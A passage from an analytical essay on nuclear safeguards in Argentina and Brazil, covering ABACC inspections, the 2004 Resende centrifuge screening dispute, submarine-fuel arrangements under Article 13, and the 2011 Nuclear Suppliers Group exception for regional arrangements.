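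Marzo and colleagues describe more than 3,200 ABACC inspections and mention no violation. That record can't show whether the inspections were strict, because if both countries were honest, lax inspections would have produced the same result. A better test would be a case in which one country's inspectors reported something that both governments would rather have kept quiet.

Cross-inspection therefore seems fairly reliable at catching one country cheating the other at declared plants. Its value at undeclared sites depends on whether inspectors have the right to visit them. It is less reliable when both countries would prefer to ignore a problem. The IAEA's separate measurements partly offset this weakness, because its inspectors answer to a Board on which Argentina and Brazil are only two of many members. The 1991 protocol requires ABACC and the IAEA each to reach their own conclusions, which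 matters most when Argentina and Brazil agree with each other.

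## Two disputes over access in Brazil: hidden centrifuges and submarine fuel

Brazil has twice asked the IAEA to account for uranium without seeing all the equipment that handles it. The first dispute, in 2004, was over centrifuges at a new enrichment plant in Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. The second, which began in 2021, is over the reactor of a planned nuclear-powered submarine. ABACC had a formal role in both, so they are a fair test of whether a regional inspectorate helps or hinders the IAEA when a state wants to keep a secret.

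### What Brazil hid at Resende

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant pipes many together in groups called cascades. In 2000 Brazil's state-owned nuclear fuel company signed a contract with the navy for a commercial plant using centrifuges that the navy had designed. The first of four modules would have four cascades, according to Squassoni and Fite's 2005 article *Brazil as Litmus Test*.

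IAEA inspectors arrived in April 2004, before the plant had started operating. Brazil let them monitor the uranium entering and leaving but hid many centrifuge components from view. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that Brazil argued the centrifuges were new, proprietary technology that competitors might copy, while the IAEA wanted to see more of them to be sure that nobody was diverting uranium to a weapons programme.

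Brazil said the secret was that its centrifuges had two magnetic bearings instead of one, which it considered a large commercial advantage. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil also worried that it would have only two hours to cover the sensitive parts before inspectors came in. That would explain why it preferred permanent screens to covers that staff put up for each visit.

Both sides could find support in the Quadripartite Agreement. Article 4 requires the IAEA to take account of the need to preserve technological secrets. Article 44 allows a state to request, through ABACC, a special material balance area around a sensitive process step, so that inspectors measure what crosses the boundary without inspecting the inside. At especially sensitive plants, the measuring points can also be chosen to protect secrets, but only if the IAEA can still meet its obligations, including its duty to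 make its own measurements. Brazil therefore had good grounds for hiding a bearing, provided that the IAEA could verify the uranium without seeing the bearing.

### Verifying a plant from its flows

An enrichment plant takes in one stream of uranium and puts out two: the enriched product and the depleted waste, which engineers call tails. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium atoms, so two sums have to balance. If F, P and W are the weights of uranium in the feed, product and waste, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each, then:

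- F = P + W
- F·x(F) = P·x(P) + W·x(W)

The figures below are invented, but the proportions are realistic for a plant making reactor fuel from natural uranium.

| Stream | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 100,000 | 0.711% | 711.0 |
| Product | 11,108 | 4.0% | 444.3 |
| Waste | 88,892 | 0.3% | 266.7 |

Inspectors can check all of this from outside the centrifuge hall. They weigh the cylinders that bring in the gas and those that take it away, and they take samples to measure the enrichment. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has connected another cylinder between visits. If someone removes 500 kg of product, the output falls 500 kg short of the feed and 20 kg of uranium-235 is missing. Inspectors can detect that loss without knowing how the centrifuges are designed. As at any other plant, their measurements produce a figure for material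 unaccounted for.

The IAEA's plan for Resende followed this logic. Squassoni and Fite write that it called for extra containment and surveillance where gas enters and leaves the cascades, and that IAEA officials were reportedly confident the plan was adequate.

The method's weakness is that it only accounts for uranium counted on the way in. If the operator feeds in undeclared natural uranium through a hidden connection and takes the product out through another, the declared streams still balance.

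One defence is to compare the plant's declared production with what its machines could produce. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, calculated as P·V(x(P)) + W·V(x(W)) − F·V(x(F)), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x)). The production in the table takes about 58,600 units. The IAEA's rule of thumb is that a bomb could be made from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, which is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Making that from natural uranium, with waste of the same enrichment as in the table, would take about 5,400 units and six tonnes of feed. A plant with 9% more capacity than its operator admits could therefore produce both the amount in the table and the material for a bomb in a year, if the operator could rearrange or reuse the cascades.

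The main risk from the panels at Resende is that an inspector who can't examine the machines is much less likely to notice the extra 9%. Squassoni and Fite point out that outsiders could not tell how efficient the plant was, although Brazil's science minister seemed to be relying on assessments that its centrifuges were more efficient than Russia's.

Other evidence can narrow the gap. Inspectors who can see the pipes and valves can look for connections that aren't on the drawings, or for a loop that sends the product back for further enrichment. Swipe samples can pick up particles of highly enriched uranium, which a plant making reactor fuel should not contain. But if the operator secretly makes more uranium at the declared 4%, its particles look the same as legitimate ones. Someone would still have to enrich that uranium further at a hidden plant elsewhere, which accounting at Resende could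 not reveal.

### The compromise of late 2004

According to the Arms Control Association, Brazil announced on 18 October that it would let inspectors see the centrifuges' pipes and valves, but panels would still hide other components. Inspectors visited the next day and returned from 16 to 18 November to verify the plant's design.

Later that month, the two sides described their progress differently. Brazilian officials said the IAEA had verified the design and that this was the basis for a deal on inspections. An IAEA spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact* said the agency was still assessing how it would inspect the plant. In a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, a Brazilian diplomat said that reports of preliminary approval sounded correct, but that as far as he knew Brazil had received no formal reply. With the IAEA's approval, the plant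 would first enrich small amounts of uranium for six to eight months, according to MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004).

Squassoni and Fite write that the two sides "apparently" reached a compromise that let Brazil keep the bearings covered in the first module but required it to redesign the centrifuge casings for later ones. The redesign was presumably meant to let the casings hide the bearings while inspectors saw the rest of the machine. If so, Brazil kept the bearings secret and the IAEA limited the screening to the first four cascades. The IAEA also got to see the pipework, which is more useful for finding a hidden feed line than seeing the bearings would have been.

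### Critics and defenders

Milhollin and Palmer (2004) made the harshest case while the talks were still going on. In *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, published by the Wisconsin Project, they argued that the plant could fuel several nuclear weapons a year if Brazil configured it for that purpose, and that any concession would set a precedent for Iran. They also doubted that Brazil was worried about its trade secrets, and suggested it was more likely hiding where its centrifuges had come from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, the European enrichment company. Germany wanted to prosecute him for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and Milhollin and Palmer cite evidence that he and other experts had also helped Brazil.

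Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. The theory about its origin is plausible but unproven. It would be a less alarming explanation than a weapons programme, since a government can be embarrassed about how it got a machine without intending to misuse it. But it would not reassure anyone about the plant's capacity, because the panels would hide that as well as the technology's origin.

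Suspicion was greater because the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had just admitted supplying centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and inspectors were having trouble in Iran. Some observers estimated that Resende could make enough highly enriched uranium for six bombs a year. Brazil vigorously denied this. In August 2005 José Sarney, the former president who had opened the Aramar centrifuge plant to Argentine visitors, confirmed that Brazil's military had sought nuclear weapons more than two decades earlier.

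Brazil's foreign ministry objected to any comparison with rogue states. Its note, quoted in Agência Brasil's *Foreign Ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004), said that the country had complied with ABACC and IAEA safeguards since 1994 and that nobody had ever doubted its compliance. According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil resented the pressure because it had assumed, when it joined the NPT, that it would take on no new safeguards duties and could keep and expand its nuclear industry. They found no reason to question its commitment to remain without nuclear weapons, though they thought its secrecy had undercut the spirit of that commitment.

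Brazil's good record was a reason to think that it would not cheat, but the IAEA still had to be able to find out if it did. The settlement met that requirement reasonably well for declared uranium, but less well for undeclared feed. How much less depends on details of the inspection plan that neither side made public.

### ABACC's part at Resende

ABACC seems to have affected the process but not the outcome. Under the Quadripartite Agreement, Brazil had to send the plant's design information to the IAEA through ABACC, and any request for a special balance area would also have gone through ABACC. But Squassoni and Fite describe the talks over the panels as between Brazil and the IAEA, and give ABACC no role in the compromise. The dispute still lasted seven months and became an international controversy.

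Because of ABACC, Brazil's foreign ministry could also defend the country by pointing to ten years of compliance with two inspectorates, not just one. This was a fair argument about the uranium they had inspected, but it could not show that the IAEA had enough access to a plant that had not yet begun enrichment.

ABACC could have sent Argentine engineers behind the panels to tell the IAEA how many centrifuges there were and roughly what they could do, but this would have suited neither the IAEA nor Brazil. The IAEA would have had to delegate the judgement of the plant's capacity to ABACC and take its word for the result. Brazil was unlikely to trust Argentina with a trade secret, because Argentina has its own enrichment technology and, as Squassoni and Fite suggest, did not want Brazil to outshine it. Engineers from a neighbouring country who know enough about enrichment to inspect a plant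 well can also understand the secrets they are not supposed to learn there.

ABACC is more useful at the edge of the screened area, where inspectors have had to do most of their work since the dispute. Dunlap writes that the US Department of Energy has helped ABACC update the measuring systems at Brazil's enrichment plants. ABACC's 1999 cooperation agreement with Euratom also covers ways to safeguard such plants. Better scales and detectors reduce the error in the uranium balance for both ABACC and the IAEA, but they don't help account for uranium that bypasses the scales.

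### What Article 13 allows

Brazil's navy, which designed the Resende centrifuges, also wants a submarine that runs on enriched uranium. The NPT does not forbid reactors in warships, and the standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw the fuel for those reactors from safeguards. Article 14 of the 1973 Euratom agreement includes this provision, but Argentina and Brazil obtained different wording in Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement.

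| Question | Euratom agreement, Article 14 | Quadripartite Agreement, Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses qualify? | Military uses that the NPT does not forbid | Powering or operating vehicles, including submarines and prototypes; other permitted uses only if the IAEA agrees |
| What happens to safeguards? | They do not apply during that use | "Special procedures" apply during that use |
| What must the state promise? | It will not use the material for nuclear explosives in the meantime | The same |
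| What must the IAEA be told? | The total quantity and composition of the material, and any exports | The same |
| What can the IAEA not demand? | A right to approve the activity, or classified knowledge of it | The same |
| When does normal inspection return? | When the material returns to a peaceful activity | When the material goes to any other nuclear activity |

The important difference, in the second row, is that the parties arrange for safeguards to stop under the Euratom agreement but for special procedures under Article 13. The word "special" leaves room for inspection to continue in a different form. The wider scope of the agreement containing Article 13 supports this reading, because it covers all nuclear activities, not only peaceful ones, and so always includes a submarine's fuel.

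Someone arguing for minimal inspection could also cite Article 13, which limits the arrangement to matters such as timing, procedure and reporting, and bars it from covering how the state uses the material in the activity. The agreement's "other procedures" apply again once the material returns to ordinary nuclear work, which implies that they are suspended until then. The only continuing duty Article 13 spells out is to keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition, and of exports. It therefore allows inspection of submarine fuel but does not specify any.

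It is also vague about when the special procedures begin, because they apply only while the material "is used" for propulsion. Fuel might count as in use when it leaves the factory, when it reaches the naval base or when technicians load it into the reactor. The earlier the starting point, the longer the fuel is out of routine inspection, and the arrangement has to specify which point applies.

### Five years of talks

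Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to discuss an arrangement. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), a report to its Board, gives the fullest account of what followed:

- In May 2022 Brazil proposed its own set of special procedures, and the three-way discussions with ABACC and the IAEA began the next day.
- In October and November 2022 the IAEA visited the relevant plants and presented a proposal of its own, which it had designed to protect sensitive information.
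- In May 2023 Brazil sent preliminary information about the planned facilities, through ABACC.
- Between then and November 2024 the three held four more technical meetings, mostly about a land-based prototype of the reactor and how to apply safeguards without exposing secrets.
- In September 2024 Brazil updated the prototype's design information at the request of the IAEA and ABACC. Inspectors tested a procedure for checking the building against its design as construction goes on and more of it becomes sensitive.

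That procedure is a modest gain because inspectors have been entering a naval reactor site before the main arrangement exists. They can do so because the ordinary rules on design information already apply to the site. The IAEA also ran a workshop in Brazil in February 2024 on designing plants so that inspectors can do their work. Planning space for a camera at the design stage is much easier than cutting it into a finished reactor compartment.

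The IAEA has had to seek some information about Brazil's submarines from France. In March 2024, during a visit by the French president, public reports said that France would go on helping with the submarines. France has an Additional Protocol that obliges it to report certain nuclear cooperation, so the IAEA wrote to Paris. France replied in October that its help since 2008 had been with the conventional parts of the vessels, and that it would report anything its legal obligations covered. The IAEA could not require such declarations from Brazil, which has no Additional Protocol.

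According to *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Shimizu, 2025), the technical talks had sped up by November 2025 and inspectors were checking the design regularly. The talks had not settled the main issue and had no deadline. Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the navy's nuclear programme, said in an interview republished in Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026) that Brazil could not make concessions that compromised its defence. He also opposed adopting the Additional Protocol, which people at the IAEA had suggested as a way forward.

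In November 2026 Brazil was still negotiating an arrangement for naval fuel, and no country had yet concluded one, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Australia was also in talks, and South Korea had begun talks in October.

Brazil has time to settle the arrangement. Rabello spoke of starting the reactor prototype within five years and launching the submarine in 2037. Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, has since reported another year's delay, with the navy asking for $194 million more a year. Construction is still moving ahead. On 1 December 2026, Jornal do Comércio's *Licença permite construção de casco de pressão do primeiro submarino de propulsão* (2026) reported a licence to build the pressure hull. The arrangement is more urgent than the submarine's launch date suggests,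 because Article 13 also covers the prototype, which will need fuel years earlier.

### Can anyone verify fuel in a submarine?

A naval programme could give a state a lawful way to move bomb-usable material out of inspectors' reach. A government could enrich uranium in a declared plant, announce that it was for submarines and take it to a naval base. It could then refuse to let inspectors see the uranium on the grounds that the fuel's design was a military secret. Inspectors might not learn that the government had used the uranium in a weapon until it failed to return the material for inspection.

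Rauf (2026) argues in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine* that the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean programmes will exploit critical weaknesses in the NPT and its safeguards, with several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium at stake. The risk depends on the fuel, because weapons-grade fuel is close to being usable in a bomb, whereas low-enriched fuel needs more enrichment first. Brazilian naval officials have said that modern fuels no longer require weapons-grade uranium, but Squassoni and Fite note that a plant making even 20% enriched uranium would need much more intrusive inspection.

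The more serious danger may be how other states use the precedent. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports that Iran says it needs its enriched uranium, including the stock at 60%, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines. The IAEA estimated that stock at about 440 kg before the attacks of June 2025 and has been unable to verify it since. If Brazil obtained an arrangement that amounted to little more than a yearly total, Iran could ask for the same, citing Brazil as a respectable example. InDepthNews says the terms for Australia and Brazil will set precedents for all later applicants.

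Brazil and the IAEA can reply that special procedures are meant to prevent this. All the Brazilian plants that will make the fuel are under IAEA and ABACC safeguards, so inspectors should know how much enriched uranium goes into the fuel. The IAEA says it wants to reach a "credible and soundly-based conclusion" that nobody diverts the fuel while the special procedures apply. It has promised to protect classified information, as the agreement requires.

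The IAEA has not published its proposal, but the technique would probably resemble the one at Resende, with inspectors measuring at the boundary without seeing the secret part inside. For example, they could measure the fuel at the factory and put it in a sealed container. At the naval base, they could check the seal, confirm that the container was empty after loading, and seal the reactor compartment. They could check that seal whenever the submarine returned to port, and count the fuel elements when they were finally removed.

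Submarine fuel is harder to verify than a centrifuge plant because inspectors must wait much longer to close the material balance. A centrifuge plant turns feed into product and waste within a short time, so inspectors can compare the flows every year. A reactor core may stay in a submarine for many years. During that time, the seal is their only evidence that the fuel is still there, and they can't check the seal at sea.

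The reactor also consumes its fuel. If 100 kg of uranium-235 goes in and 60 kg comes out, inspectors can check whether the reactor burned the other 40 kg only if they know how much energy it produced. That would help reveal how far and how fast the submarine had travelled, which a navy would not willingly tell outsiders. Inspectors would not need this information if they could count sealed fuel elements, provided that the seals are good and nobody can swap an element for a dummy. Special procedures of this kind could give real assurance, but Article 13 guarantees only a yearly statement of the total quantity, which could not provide that assurance.

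It is also unclear who decides whether the arrangement is good enough. Under Article 13, it is an agreement between the state and the IAEA. The Director General has said he will send the finished text to the Board for "appropriate action", without specifying whether that means approval. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, the Australian mission in Vienna supports sending it to the Board but opposes any parallel process, arguing that this would expose technical work to political influence. Australia also has a stake in the procedure because it has its own submarine arrangement to negotiate.

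### ABACC's part in the submarine talks

ABACC has been much more visible in this dispute. It has taken part in the technical discussions from the start, helps to inspect the prototype, and has worked with Brazil and the IAEA on the procedure for checking the design. It will also need its own safeguards approach for the site. Its involvement has changed the process, probably for the better, because some of the people designing the inspections already know Brazil's fuel plants.

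There is no outcome yet, so ABACC cannot have changed it. ABACC also has little formal power over the outcome, because under Article 13 Brazil informs the IAEA through ABACC but makes the arrangement with the IAEA alone. Brazil could in theory accept terms that ABACC's own experts thought too weak. ABACC's governing Commission could hardly object on their behalf, since Brazil appoints half its members.

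The regional agreement has had more influence than the regional inspectorate. Argentina and Brazil wanted to keep the option of nuclear propulsion when they negotiated it in 1991, and the wording they obtained gives the IAEA a better legal basis for tracking submarine fuel than the Euratom agreement does. A single state could have accepted the same wording without a regional body.

Relying on ABACC instead of the IAEA would be even less attractive for submarine fuel than at Resende. A navy has at least as much reason to hide a submarine from a neighbouring country's engineers as from the IAEA's. Argentina would also have a conflict of interest in judging the terms, because Article 13 applies to it too and it could later benefit from any leniency towards Brazil. If only ABACC inspectors could follow the fuel, other governments would have to trust Argentina to look closely and Brazil to let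 it.

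## The 2011 supplier rule: ABACC in place of the Additional Protocol

In both Brazilian disputes, ABACC worked alongside the IAEA and did not replace it. But in June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), in which governments that export nuclear technology agree on common conditions of sale, adopted a rule that accepts a regional arrangement such as ABACC in place of an Additional Protocol. The rule covers sales of equipment for enriching uranium or for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both technologies can produce material for bombs.

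### Why suppliers wanted the Protocol

Supplier governments set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test. It now has 48 member governments (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026), two more than in 2011. The NSG is not a formal organisation and its guidelines are not legally binding (Arms Control Today, *NSG Revises Rules on Sensitive Exports*), so each government applies them through its own export laws. Members adopt the guidelines by consensus, so any member, including Argentina or Brazil, can block a change.

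Since 1992 the guidelines have made a comprehensive safeguards agreement a condition of selling listed nuclear items to a non-nuclear-weapon state, with narrow exceptions. The group's account, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2026), treats enrichment and reprocessing as "particularly sensitive". Yet for decades the only extra condition on them was that suppliers exercise "restraint". Hibbs (2010), in *Nuclear Suppliers Group and the IAEA Additional Protocol*, notes that the group had no way to settle disagreements about what restraint meant.

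Secret procurement networks made that vagueness look dangerous. The buyer's engineers learn from running the plant they bought and could secretly build a second one, which the first plant's accounts would not reveal. Suppliers therefore wanted the buyer to have an Additional Protocol. President George W. Bush had first wanted to ban such sales to newcomers. After he dropped that position in 2008, the United States helped lead the drafting of criteria instead.

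Argentina, Brazil and South Africa objected to making the Protocol a condition of supply. South Africa had a Protocol but did not want suppliers to demand one. Pretorius, a political scientist at the University of the Western Cape, links its diplomacy to an effort to limit the harm that being denied technology would do to South Africa and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement. Argentina and Brazil had no Protocol, and the drafters tried to win them over with an exception that only they qualified for.

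### From "the same objective" to "pending this"

The exception first appeared in a draft of late 2008. The G8 countries began to follow that draft voluntarily in 2009, but the NSG failed to adopt it in June 2010, mainly because Turkey objected. The draft let suppliers consider the "stability and security" of the buyer's region, and Turkey feared suppliers would count Turkey as part of the Middle East. Other members offered to remove the phrase, but by then Turkey opposed any restriction that went beyond the NPT.

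The members agreed on a text a year later at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011) contains it. Under paragraph 6(c), suppliers should approve a transfer only when the buyer has brought into force a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol "or, pending this, is implementing appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA". Those agreements must include a "regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials", and the IAEA's Board must have approved them. The paragraph does not name ABACC, but Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon members already have Protocols, so only Argentina and Brazil need the exception.

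The negotiators changed the 2008 wording, which Hibbs quotes, in ways that matter to the argument over equivalence.

| Point | Draft of late 2008 | Rule of June 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer must have done | Signed, ratified or begun implementing a regional arrangement | Be implementing safeguards agreements that include one |
| The IAEA's part | It has approved the arrangement | Its Board has approved it, and the buyer cooperates with the IAEA |
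| Relation to the Protocol | The arrangement "operates to achieve the same objective" | The arrangement counts "pending this" |

Under the second row, an arrangement that neighbours run without the IAEA does not qualify. Argentina and Brazil qualify only because the Quadripartite Agreement lets the IAEA inspect their plants.

As worded, the exception is temporary, because "pending this" means that the regional arrangement counts only until a Protocol is brought into force. But the rule sets no deadline, does not require the buyer to open talks on a Protocol, and does not provide for a review of the exception. The members did set a timetable in the next paragraph of the guidelines, which requires a review every five years, starting in 2013, of the arrangements for exporting enrichment technology.

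The rule is therefore unclear about a state that has said it will not accept a Protocol. One supplier could refuse to sell to it because no Protocol is pending. Another could sell because, under the text, only the agreements the buyer is implementing now matter. Both readings are defensible, and the guidelines have no court to decide between them. Although the exception is worded as provisional, it has been open-ended in practice.

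The exception means only that a government selling to Brazil would not be departing from the guidelines merely because Brazil has no Protocol. It does not entitle Argentina or Brazil to buy anything. The buyer must also meet six other criteria, among them full compliance with the NPT and effective export controls of its own. Each supplier may add conditions and weigh "any relevant factors", and should consult the other members before a transfer begins. For enrichment, suppliers should also seek a binding promise that the plant will not enrich uranium beyond 20%, and they should supply established technology on terms that prevent the buyer from copying it.

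### Did the suppliers call the two equivalent?

Brazil's Defense White Paper states, in its chapter *The 21st Century Strategic Environment*, that since June 2011 the NSG has acknowledged the Quadripartite Agreement as giving guarantees equivalent, "in political terms", to those of an Additional Protocol. That qualification lets Brazil admit that the two differ in law and in what inspectors may do, while maintaining that suppliers should treat them alike.

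Others have described the rule as though it simply required the Protocol. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Applauds New Guidelines on Sensitive Nuclear Technology* said that it barred sales to states that do not allow the monitoring a Protocol provides. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011) referred more loosely to "agreed standards" for safeguards. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a brief from a research centre in Vienna, gives a Protocol in the buyer's country as an example of the further conditions.

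Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, in *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*, take a position between these. Goorevich chaired the NSG's Consultative Group, so he knew the negotiations firsthand but also had reason to defend their result. They argue that the rule does not declare ABACC equivalent to a Protocol and was not meant to. In their view, the suppliers accepted that mutual inspection gives more assurance than a comprehensive agreement alone, and that this was enough for two countries that already had enrichment technology and a clean record. They read "pending this" as expressing hope that both countries will eventually conclude Protocols or at least adopt the key elements of one.

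The change of wording between 2008 and 2011 supports them against Brazil. The draft's phrase "the same objective" came closest to treating ABACC and the Protocol as equivalent, and the members replaced it with one that treats the Protocol as still to come. Hibbs had criticized the draft for suggesting this equivalence, arguing that a Protocol is a legal document that gives inspectors rights, whereas ABACC is an institution, and that the agreement under which ABACC works with the IAEA contains none of those rights.

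Jonas and colleagues are less convincing when they explain why the suppliers agreed. They write that "one must assume" the governments understood the difference between the two systems. They probably did, but Argentina and Brazil were among those governments and could have vetoed any text. ABACC's record might have persuaded the group, or the group might have conceded the point to reach consensus, and the wording would be the same either way. Hibbs took the second view of the draft, calling it a political compromise by states that wanted the Protocol to apply to everyone else. The ambiguity let governments with different aims accept the same sentence, as did the phrase "together with other States" in the NPT.

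Hibbs's larger worry was that an exception for two countries would weaken the effort to make the Protocol a universal standard. This could happen if other states asked for their own regional arrangements to qualify for the exception, but none had done so when Jonas and colleagues wrote. They also thought the suppliers might well judge a newer arrangement differently, since it would lack ABACC's history.

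### What ABACC can find and what a Protocol adds

The technical difference is easiest to see by asking how a government might cheat.

| What a government might do | Under the Quadripartite Agreement, with ABACC | What a Protocol would add |
|---|---|---|
| Remove uranium from a declared plant | Measurements, seals and cameras should reveal the loss | Little |
| Run undeclared uranium through a declared plant | Design checks and swipe samples may reveal it | Access to the rest of the site |
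| Make centrifuges in a workshop that holds no uranium | It need not declare the workshop to the IAEA | It must declare the workshop, and the IAEA can ask to visit |
| Enrich uranium at a hidden plant | Only a special inspection could reach the plant | Visits on request, with environmental samples |

ABACC and the IAEA are strong in the first row of the table, where a second inspectorate also adds the most. Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, reports that ABACC has carried out more than 3,500 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced, and that on an average day three or four of its inspectors are on a mission. But these inspections take place at sites that the two countries have declared.

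The third row shows that an Additional Protocol adds reporting duties as well as access. A country with a Protocol breaches it by failing to declare a centrifuge workshop, so the IAEA can act before the country has enriched anything. Without a Protocol, a secret workshop breaks no reporting duty to the IAEA until uranium arrives.

The visits that a Protocol allows, called "complementary access", lie between routine and special inspections. Requesting a special inspection is close to making an accusation, so the IAEA has a strong reason not to do it on thin evidence. Under a Protocol, it can ask about a building because a satellite picture or a trade record does not fit the state's declaration. Some of those records come from exporting states, which must report sales of equipment on the Protocol's list. That list derives from the NSG's, as VCDNP explains. If a country with a Protocol sold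 Brazil centrifuge parts, the IAEA would learn of the sale from that country but would have no Protocol under which to look for the parts in Brazil.

An Additional Protocol increases the number of activities a cheating state must hide and the number of declarations it must keep consistent. It does not guarantee discovery, because inspectors still need some idea of where to look and a state can refuse or delay access.

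### Could the neighbours know anyway?

The best argument for ABACC here is that Argentina and Brazil know things about each other that aren't in any declaration. Their nuclear industries are small, and the inspectors work in them. A hidden Brazilian enrichment plant would need centrifuge engineers, and their Argentine colleagues might notice that some were missing from their usual jobs. Jonas and colleagues partly agree, writing that the arrangements address undeclared activities only indirectly, through the confidence the two countries have gained.

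That confidence is real evidence for Argentina, which can weigh what its own engineers and diplomats have learned, but it is weaker evidence for everyone else. Suppose Argentina had a 50% chance of learning about a hidden workshop in Brazil and, as in the earlier example, a 30% chance of keeping quiet if it did. Other governments would then hear about the workshop only 35% of the time. These figures are invented, but with any realistic figures, outsiders would still depend on Argentina to discover the workshop and then tell them about it.

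ABACC must send the IAEA its inspection reports, but that duty doesn't cover informal knowledge, such as gossip about missing engineers. The IAEA could use such knowledge only if there were a duty to report it and a right to follow it up. Hibbs points out that nothing in ABACC's founding rules or its agreement with the IAEA prevents it from taking on powers like those in the Protocol, if both governments agree. Giving ABACC the right to visit undeclared sites would close much of the gap between the two countries. The IAEA would still need its own access to those sites to reach an independent conclusion.

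### The price in the IAEA's yearly finding

Suppliers can decide how much evidence they need for a sale, but their decision does not change what the IAEA can conclude. Because Argentina and Brazil have no Additional Protocol, the IAEA's finding for them covers only the nuclear material they have declared. They were among the 32 states without a Protocol that received this narrower finding for 2025.

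Most of the EU's nuclear industry outside France is under integrated safeguards, which the IAEA applies only where it has drawn the broader conclusion. Argentina and Brazil, for which it has not drawn that conclusion, also have a regional inspectorate and a comprehensive agreement, so the difference comes from the Additional Protocol. The European Union, despite having Euratom, told the IAEA's Board in June 2026 that Protocols are "indispensable" for credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities.

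The IAEA also reaches the narrower finding for countries with almost no nuclear industry and for states whose Protocol it is still evaluating, so the finding does not imply wrongdoing. Those evaluations can end in the broader conclusion, but Argentina and Brazil cannot receive it without a Protocol. Jonas and colleagues write that the IAEA is in effect unable to conclude that states without a Protocol are fully meeting their NPT commitments. In 2010 Hibbs counted only six states with significant nuclear activities and no Protocol: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela.

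Marzo, who has long written about ABACC from within it, thinks the IAEA undervalues regional inspectorates. He calculates that about 37% of its 2023 safeguards spending went on the countries covered by Euratom and ABACC. A group of experts convened by the Director General in 1999 proposed ways to use regional findings, and later studies suggested auditing those findings statistically, but according to Marzo the IAEA adopted neither idea. The IAEA calls a regional system's effectiveness an important factor but has never published the standard a system must meet to count as effective.

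That last complaint is fair, because without a published standard ABACC cannot prove that it has earned lighter inspection, and the IAEA cannot easily prove otherwise. But the remedy would reduce the number of inspection days at declared plants and would not change the yearly finding.

### Why neither country has accepted a Protocol

Brazil has given many reasons for not accepting an Additional Protocol, and the most consistent is disarmament. In its December 2008 defence strategy, it refused further safeguards duties until the nuclear-weapon states made significant progress on disarmament, and at the 2010 NPT Review Conference it asked for a timetable. According to Hibbs, Brazilian officials also indicated that Brazil would be less likely to accept a Protocol if the United States failed to ratify New START, its arms treaty with Russia. Brazil still did not accept a Protocol after the United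 States ratified the treaty.

Brazil regards the NPT as a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons keep accepting new duties while the states with them neglect theirs. Improving ABACC would not resolve this complaint, and neither would proof that the Protocol helps inspectors find hidden plants.

Industrial secrecy is the other main reason. In June 2010 Samuel Pinheiro Guimarães, the minister for strategic affairs, called the Protocol a tool of industrial espionage by advanced nuclear states. The dispute at Resende shows that Brazil took this concern seriously. The model Protocol lets a state arrange "managed access", for example by covering equipment, so that inspectors can work without learning commercial secrets. But Brazil had already fought for months over panels in one declared plant, and it might not want to repeat the argument at other sites.

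Brazil has also argued that a Protocol would be expensive, would hold back its nuclear industry and would be unnecessary, because its constitution and the Treaty of Tlatelolco already forbid nuclear weapons. But a Protocol would help check whether Brazil is keeping those commitments. Hibbs adds another motive, which is that Brazil would have to disclose its stocks of high-level radioactive waste, and these would be evidence of past nuclear work that it never declared.

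Argentina had explained very little of its reasoning when Hibbs wrote. It may share some of Brazil's objections. It also has a reason not to move first, since accepting a Protocol alone would isolate Brazil and give the two countries different obligations under a system they built to be equal. This reason is inferred from Argentina's situation, and its government has not announced it.

The clearest recent statement from Brazil came from Admiral Rabello, who opposed the Protocol in 2026 during the submarine talks. He spoke for the part of the state with the most to keep from inspectors, so his view may be firmer than the foreign ministry's. Argentina's current reasoning is harder to establish. Accepting a Protocol would open the way to the broader conclusion and then to integrated safeguards. It would do little for either country as a buyer, because the 2011 exception already lets suppliers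 accept ABACC in place of the Protocol.

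## North and South Korea: a mutual inspection scheme that never began

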